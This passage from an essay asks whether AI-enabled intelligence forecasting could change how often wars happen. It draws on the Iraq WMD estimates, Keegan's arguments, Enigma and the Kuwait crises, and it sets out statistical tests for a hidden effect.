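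Even if intelligence failures can't be eliminated, they can become less common, as plane crashes have. *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?* (Wirtz 2024) repeats Betts's point that accurate signals always exist somewhere before a major failure. But software that finds these signals will help only if the leader is willing to listen. Brenner's example of a leader who was unwilling to listen is President Trump, who was certain that Iran's government would collapse before it could close the Strait of Hormuz.

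Leaders can also use intelligence selectively. Before the Iraq war, a special Pentagon unit searched for links between Saddam and al-Qaeda, then accused the intelligence agencies of overlooking an alliance that their analysts did not believe existed. Pillar said at the Council on Foreign Relations that policymakers had picked out raw reports to make a point. According to the Sun Journal, he also wrote that if the agencies' overall work on Iraq had implied any policy, it was to avoid war. The agencies thought Iraq was probably several years from a nuclear weapon and Saddam was unlikely to use any banned weapons against the United States unless his regime was in mortal danger.

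FPRI's *Paul Pillar on Iraq* (2006) mocks this account as the complaint of an analyst who felt slighted. Pillar's critics have a fair point about the weapons, because the October estimate stated flatly that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Officials who said the same were accurately repeating intelligence that was wrong. In Britain, the Iraq Inquiry found that the government presented the threat with unjustified certainty and underestimated the consequences of the invasion despite explicit warnings.

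AI could make this kind of selection much easier. The Pentagon unit needed people to read old reports, but one official with a language model could now search millions of them in an afternoon for links between two enemies. The same model could find evidence against a link, if the official asked for it. Erskine and Miller note that America's 18 intelligence organisations will probably develop separate AI systems, which could give a president competing assessments and let him choose the one he liked.

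Agencies could use AI to expose political pressure. In a study of Iraq, the Carnegie Endowment found a dramatic shift between earlier assessments and the October 2002 estimate, and suspected that policymakers had influenced it. If an agency stored each AI forecast with its date and evidence, investigators could see whether a forecast had changed without new evidence.

Erskine and Miller also worry that leaders will defer to AI too readily. Leaders probably ignore it in some cases and defer to it in others. A president with strong views about an old enemy may dismiss a forecast that contradicts those views, but accept one about a country he has barely thought about. If that is right, AI will influence decisions most in unfamiliar crises, where leaders are also least able to spot its mistakes.

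### How long an advantage lasts

The British historian John Keegan argued in *Intelligence in War* (2003) that knowing the enemy's plans helps much less than being able to beat him. In May 1941, for example, British codebreakers gave the commander on Crete the German plan of attack, and he still lost the island in less than two weeks. Keegan concluded that "it is force, not fraud or forethought, that counts" (quoted in Warner's review, also titled *Intelligence in War*, in the CIA's journal).

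Warner agrees with Keegan's general point and says few historians would dispute it, but he objects that Keegan leaves out the intelligence provided to national leaders. The battles Keegan studies took place in wars that had already begun, so they are weak evidence about why wars start. A review published by the Hoover Institution goes further and argues that Keegan's conclusions do not follow from his findings. One of Keegan's own cases is the Battle of Midway in 1942, where codebreakers helped a smaller American fleet ambush the Japanese and sink four aircraft carriers.

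Weisiger makes a similar argument about AI. Software that could simulate a battle perfectly might find the least deadly route through prepared defences, but many soldiers would still die taking it. In Ukraine's summer 2023 offensive, for example, troops advanced only a few kilometres through the minefields in most places, even though satellites had photographed the Russian trenches for months. Weisiger expects advanced AI to make well-supplied defences stronger still. If he is right, sceptics should expect AI to prevent some wars by making conquest look less promising.

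An intelligent enemy also avoids being predictable. Suppose an attacker can take either of two roads and the defender can block only one. If the attacker chooses by tossing a coin, no forecasting program can be expected to be right more than half the time. A drone that films the attacker's column turning onto one of the roads shows the defender which to block, provided the defender still has time to move its troops. Rivals can therefore limit the value of better forecasting more easily than the value of better observation.

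Goldfarb and Lindsay expect a state to adapt when its enemy uses AI to make good predictions. It might feed the enemy's software false data, invent tactics that are missing from the software's data, or try to divide the enemy's allies. They think this could make wars fought with AI longer and less decisive. That would be a large change, but it would not necessarily make wars more or less frequent.

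Adaptation takes time, and a state may not know that it needs to adapt. Germany used the Enigma cipher machine throughout the Second World War without realising how many of its messages the British were reading. In February 1942 its navy added a fourth rotor to the machines on its Atlantic submarines, which shut the codebreakers out for about ten months. A leader deciding whether to start a war may need an advantage for only a few weeks, so losing it later matters little to that decision.

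New technology can also take a long time to have its full effect. Lindsay (2024), in *The More Dismal Science*, notes that gunpowder and aircraft changed war only alongside major changes to the wider military system. AI's modest results so far are therefore poor evidence of what it will do once armies have reorganised around it.

Lonergan criticises exaggerated claims about AI and deterrence without concluding that AI has no effect. She compares it to electricity, which armies use for so many purposes that nobody could identify a single effect on war. She writes that deterrence is more likely to fail when states misunderstand each other, so reliable AI that improved their understanding would help. Pruet and colleagues expect AI to reshape the balance of power between nations. Both views could be right, because a technology can shift power a great deal while preventing some wars and causing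 others.

### Wars that did not happen

Cynthia Grabo, who spent decades as an American warning analyst, explains in *Warning Intelligence* why successful warnings are hard to count: "A non-event attracts no attention," and governments can rarely prove that a forecast saved them from disaster.

In June 1961 Iraq's ruler claimed Kuwait as Iraqi territory. Britain received reports that Iraqi tanks were moving south, and within a week of the claim it had landed troops in Kuwait. Iraq did not attack. Historians still disagree about whether it had planned to, so it is unclear whether the reports helped prevent an invasion or were a false alarm. In 1990 satellites photographed Iraqi divisions massing near the same border, but most American officials and Arab leaders thought Saddam Hussein was bluffing. He invaded on 2 August, and this failed warning is better remembered than the one in 1961.

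People who warn of an attack can also lose credibility if it does not come. Betts reports that Israel's chief of staff, David Elazar, thought Egypt would attack in May 1973. When it did not, he lost so much credibility that he could not persuade his colleagues in October.

A forecaster can also build an excellent record by ignoring every warning. Betts repeats a story about a British official who denied each year from 1903 to 1950 that war was coming and boasted that he was "only wrong twice". He was right about 96 percent of the time, but his forecasts would have been useless in 1914 and 1939, when war came.

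Intelligence may also change when and how states fight without changing whether they do, and a count of wars would not show these effects. Public warnings before Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine did not deter Putin, but they gave other governments time to prepare sanctions. According to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026), AI helped the United States plan its strikes in the war with Iran, though President Trump had many other reasons to attack.

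### What would reveal a hidden effect

Wars are so rare that it would be almost impossible to detect even a useful effect of better intelligence by counting them. Suppose 50 pairs of rivals adopt AI warning systems and 50 similar pairs do not. Each pair without the systems has a 1 percent chance of war a year, and the systems cut that chance by a fifth. After 20 years, researchers should expect about eight wars among the pairs with the systems and ten among those without, a difference that could easily be due to luck. They would need about 700 years of data to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect by the usual statistical standard. If the systems halved the risk, they would still need more than 90 years.

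Smaller disputes are more common than wars, so researchers could get an answer sooner by studying them. If each pair of states without AI-enabled intelligence systems had a 10 percent chance of a dispute each year, researchers could detect a one-fifth reduction in about 65 years. Early and Gartzke found fewer serious disputes where states had spy satellites, but governments do not adopt such technology at random, so the satellites may not be the cause.

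An average can also hide two large effects that cancel out. If AI prevented five surprise attacks and led to five preventive ones, the number of wars would not change. Researchers would need to look at how decisions were made and how wars began:

| Evidence | If intelligence has no effect | If it has a hidden effect |
|---|---|---|
| What leaders believed and planned before and after a briefing | Their plans rarely change | Some plans change, towards war or away from it |
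| An attacker's records of cancelled attacks | Leaders cancelled for other reasons | Some cancelled because their rival had noticed |
| Crises in which clouds or a broken satellite blocked the view | They develop like other crises | They bring more surprise moves or more false alarms |
| The way wars begin | Surprise is as common as before | Surprise becomes rarer, even if wars do not |

The third test comes closest to an experiment because governments do not choose the weather over a rival's bases. It is imperfect because an attacker may wait for clouds, and radar satellites can see through them. But researchers would not have to wait for a war to use it. They could compare how much each state could observe on a given day with what the two sides did next.

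The first two tests depend on documents that governments usually keep secret for decades. Agencies could make future research much easier by sealing a dated copy of each important forecast, with a note of the leader's plans before reading it and actions afterwards. The agencies would have to include forecasts of attacks that never came, and historians would later need the rival's archives to learn whether the rival had ever planned those attacks.
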